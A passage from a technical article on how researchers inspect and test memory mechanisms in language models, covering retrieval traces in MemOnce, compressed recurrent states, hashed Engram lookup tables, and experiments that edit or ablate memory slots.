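| 162198 | 316 | 406 |
| 162216 | 316 | 424 |
| 14361 | 28 | 25 |
| 28697 | 56 | 25 |
| 14760 | 28 | 424 |

Six of the seven use half-key 316 or half-key 25, so a few good matches account for nearly all of them. Six of the nine misses share a different half-key, 482. This probably means that one of the two memories supplied all the hits for this digit.

The label on a slot is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers show one token for each slot, but several tokens can write to the same slot. In stretches of 32,000 tokens from the novels that supplied the filler text, 83% of accesses went to slots that the model had accessed more than once.

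Nobody altered a slot to see whether the answer changed. The researchers froze all the changeable weights at once, which made the model considerably worse at predicting long documents, so the memory as a whole matters. Replacing the contents of the seven hits with vectors for the first digit of another code would test whether those slots determine the answer.

The gate g needs checking too, because it also controls how much of the retrieved vector the model uses. In versions whose attention layers could access the whole text, g stayed close to zero even though the lookups continued. Limiting attention to the nearest 512 tokens for most of training made the models use the memory more.

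### Attention to stored blocks

MemOnce (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the language model Qwen3.5-4B adapted to store memory tokens. It divides earlier text into blocks of 512 tokens and keeps the last 64 final-layer vectors from each. When a question arrives, it compares the question with one summary vector per block, loads the 64 blocks with the highest cosine similarity, and puts them in chronological order. The model's eight full-attention layers can then read these blocks along with the 16 most recent ones.

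A trace of MemOnce includes a list of the loaded blocks, which is short and exact because a block is either loaded or not. But a block can contain information from earlier text, because the model encodes each block with the previous 16 as context. Training also encouraged the list to match the evidence, by rewarding MemOnce for selecting the parts of each conversation that a larger model had labelled as needed for the answer. Without any blocks from long-term storage, MemOnce's average score on five memory benchmarks fell from 60.1 to 36.8.

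The attention weights are the other part of the trace. To study how the model writes to memory, the researchers placed factual statements among filler text and measured attention from the 64 stored positions, averaged over 60 synthetic cases. Facts received about as much attention as filler of the same length in the early layers, but more in the middle and later layers.

One study of how a model reads from memory used 60 questions about long conversations and loaded 16 blocks from long-term storage instead of 64. The researchers fed in the correct answer and measured attention from its tokens. Attention to the block that contained the answer peaked at layers 20 to 24 of the model's 32, where it was higher than attention to the question and higher than attention to the other 15 retrieved blocks combined. In the last layer, attention shifted back towards the question.

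This is better evidence than a single plotted example, but the researchers chose questions whose answers appeared word for word in the retrieved blocks, so the result excludes every case in which retrieval failed. Feeding in the correct answer may also have raised the attention to the block containing it, since attention often links repeated words. It would have been useful to compare questions that the model answered correctly without being given the answer with those it answered incorrectly.

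An average for each layer can suggest where information from the answer's block enters the computation, but it can't show that this happens for every question. An average of 40% might mean that the block gets 40% of the attention on each of the 60 questions, or all of it on 24 questions and none on the rest. The researchers plot the spread between cases, which helps distinguish these possibilities. They didn't remove or alter any single block to see whether the answer depends on it.

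### A state without addresses

The other 24 layers of this model keep a compressed state, a matrix S that they update at every token. Nie and colleagues write the update as

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ,

where k and v are the token's key and value, α sets how much of the old state to keep, and β sets how strongly to write. The term in brackets is the difference between v and what the state currently returns for k. To read with a query q, the layer computes Sq.

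Suppose α and β are both 1. An empty state first stores v₁ with the key (1, 0), then v₂ with the key (0.6, 0.8). A query of (0.6, 0.8) returns exactly v₂. But a query of (1, 0) returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, because the second write also changed what the state returns for the first key. The model can't get v₁ alone by reading a single row, because every row combines both values.

Even so, an observer who recorded every key, value and gate could calculate how much each token contributed to a read, as in this example. The contributions can be negative and don't have to add up to one. The observer would need the whole history to calculate them, because the state doesn't store it. A d-by-d state can store at most d values exactly, so in a long text the contributions of many tokens will interfere with each other.

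Decoders may not help much with inspecting compressed memories. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct 512 tokens of text from a model's final vector at the last token. For a small transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% for an untrained transformer and 33.5% for one trained to reproduce its input. This vector is not the same as a recurrent state, but the result shows that little of a text may be recoverable from a summary when the model wasn't trained to preserve the whole text. The summary could still have been useful for predicting the next token.

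### Addresses that come from the text

Some recent models find memory slots without comparing keys. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a lookup table. A fixed formula called a hash turns the last few tokens into row numbers in the table. A gate then controls how much of the retrieved content gets through, based on the model's current hidden state. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in two of its layers, and the gate suppresses content that conflicts with the context. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar memory in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

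*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out that the addresses come directly from the input tokens. Anyone who has the formula can therefore produce a perfect record of the lookups without running the model. For the same reason, that record contains no information about how the model processed the text, so the gate is worth recording instead.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports that the gate averaged at most 0.0141 after the final stage of training, and that the memory changed the models' internal vectors by less than 0.85% of their length. Removing the memory made almost no difference, so the developers released the models without it. They think earlier layers were already combining neighbouring tokens in a similar way. Different phrases also shared rows, which made the retrieved content noisy.

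### Changing what the slots contain

*EngramEdit* (2026) tested tables of this kind more directly. It changed 2,000 facts in a model by updating 9,253 stored vectors, then disabled the updates related to each fact. Of the 5,850 prompts that had produced the new answer, 5,228 (89%) no longer did. The original vectors stayed active throughout, so this shows that the model used the updates but doesn't test its original memory.

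*Engram Injection* (2026) reports an even more selective result. The researchers added facts to a separate bank of removable memories, then deleted some of them. Recall of the deleted facts fell from 0.98 to 0.01, while recall of the others stayed at 0.97. However, the researchers knew which units held the facts because they had put them there. Finding the right slots is much harder when ordinary training has spread a fact over hundreds of them.

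Altering slots can also show that their contents hardly matter. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines models that insert extra slots into their reasoning about images, supposedly to hold visual information. The researchers replaced the slots' contents with zeros, random noise or a fixed vector that didn't depend on the image. Accuracy changed by at most 0.027 across six settings, but changing the markers at the start and end of the group of slots had a strong effect. The models seem to have depended much more on the slots being present than on anything stored in them.

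### What changes with scale

An NTM with one read head and 128 slots produces 2,560 read weights while it outputs 20 vectors. MemOnce can load 5,120 stored vectors into each of eight layers. With only one attention head per layer, it would produce 819,200 weights over those vectors for a 20-token answer, and real models have many heads. That is too many weights for anyone to read one by one, so researchers have to choose what to count or average, and their conclusions may depend on that choice.

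Having many layers also complicates interventions. In MemOnce, the same block is available to all eight attention layers. If a researcher hides it from one layer and the answer stays the same, another layer may have supplied the information. It would be better to hide the block from every layer, then restore it one layer at a time.

Large models also have more ways to answer without the memory. As in Titan-Llama, much of the answer may come from attention layers that can see the original text. The model may also have learned the answer in training. On 500 questions about a collection of over a million tokens, Nie and colleagues found the larger of their two MemOnce models got 59.4% right with its memory and 19.6% right with no text. So for some questions, the model could have read the right block without needing it. Researchers could check this by replacing a fact in the source text with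 an invented one before the model stores it. If the model then gives the invented answer, it can't have learned that answer in training.
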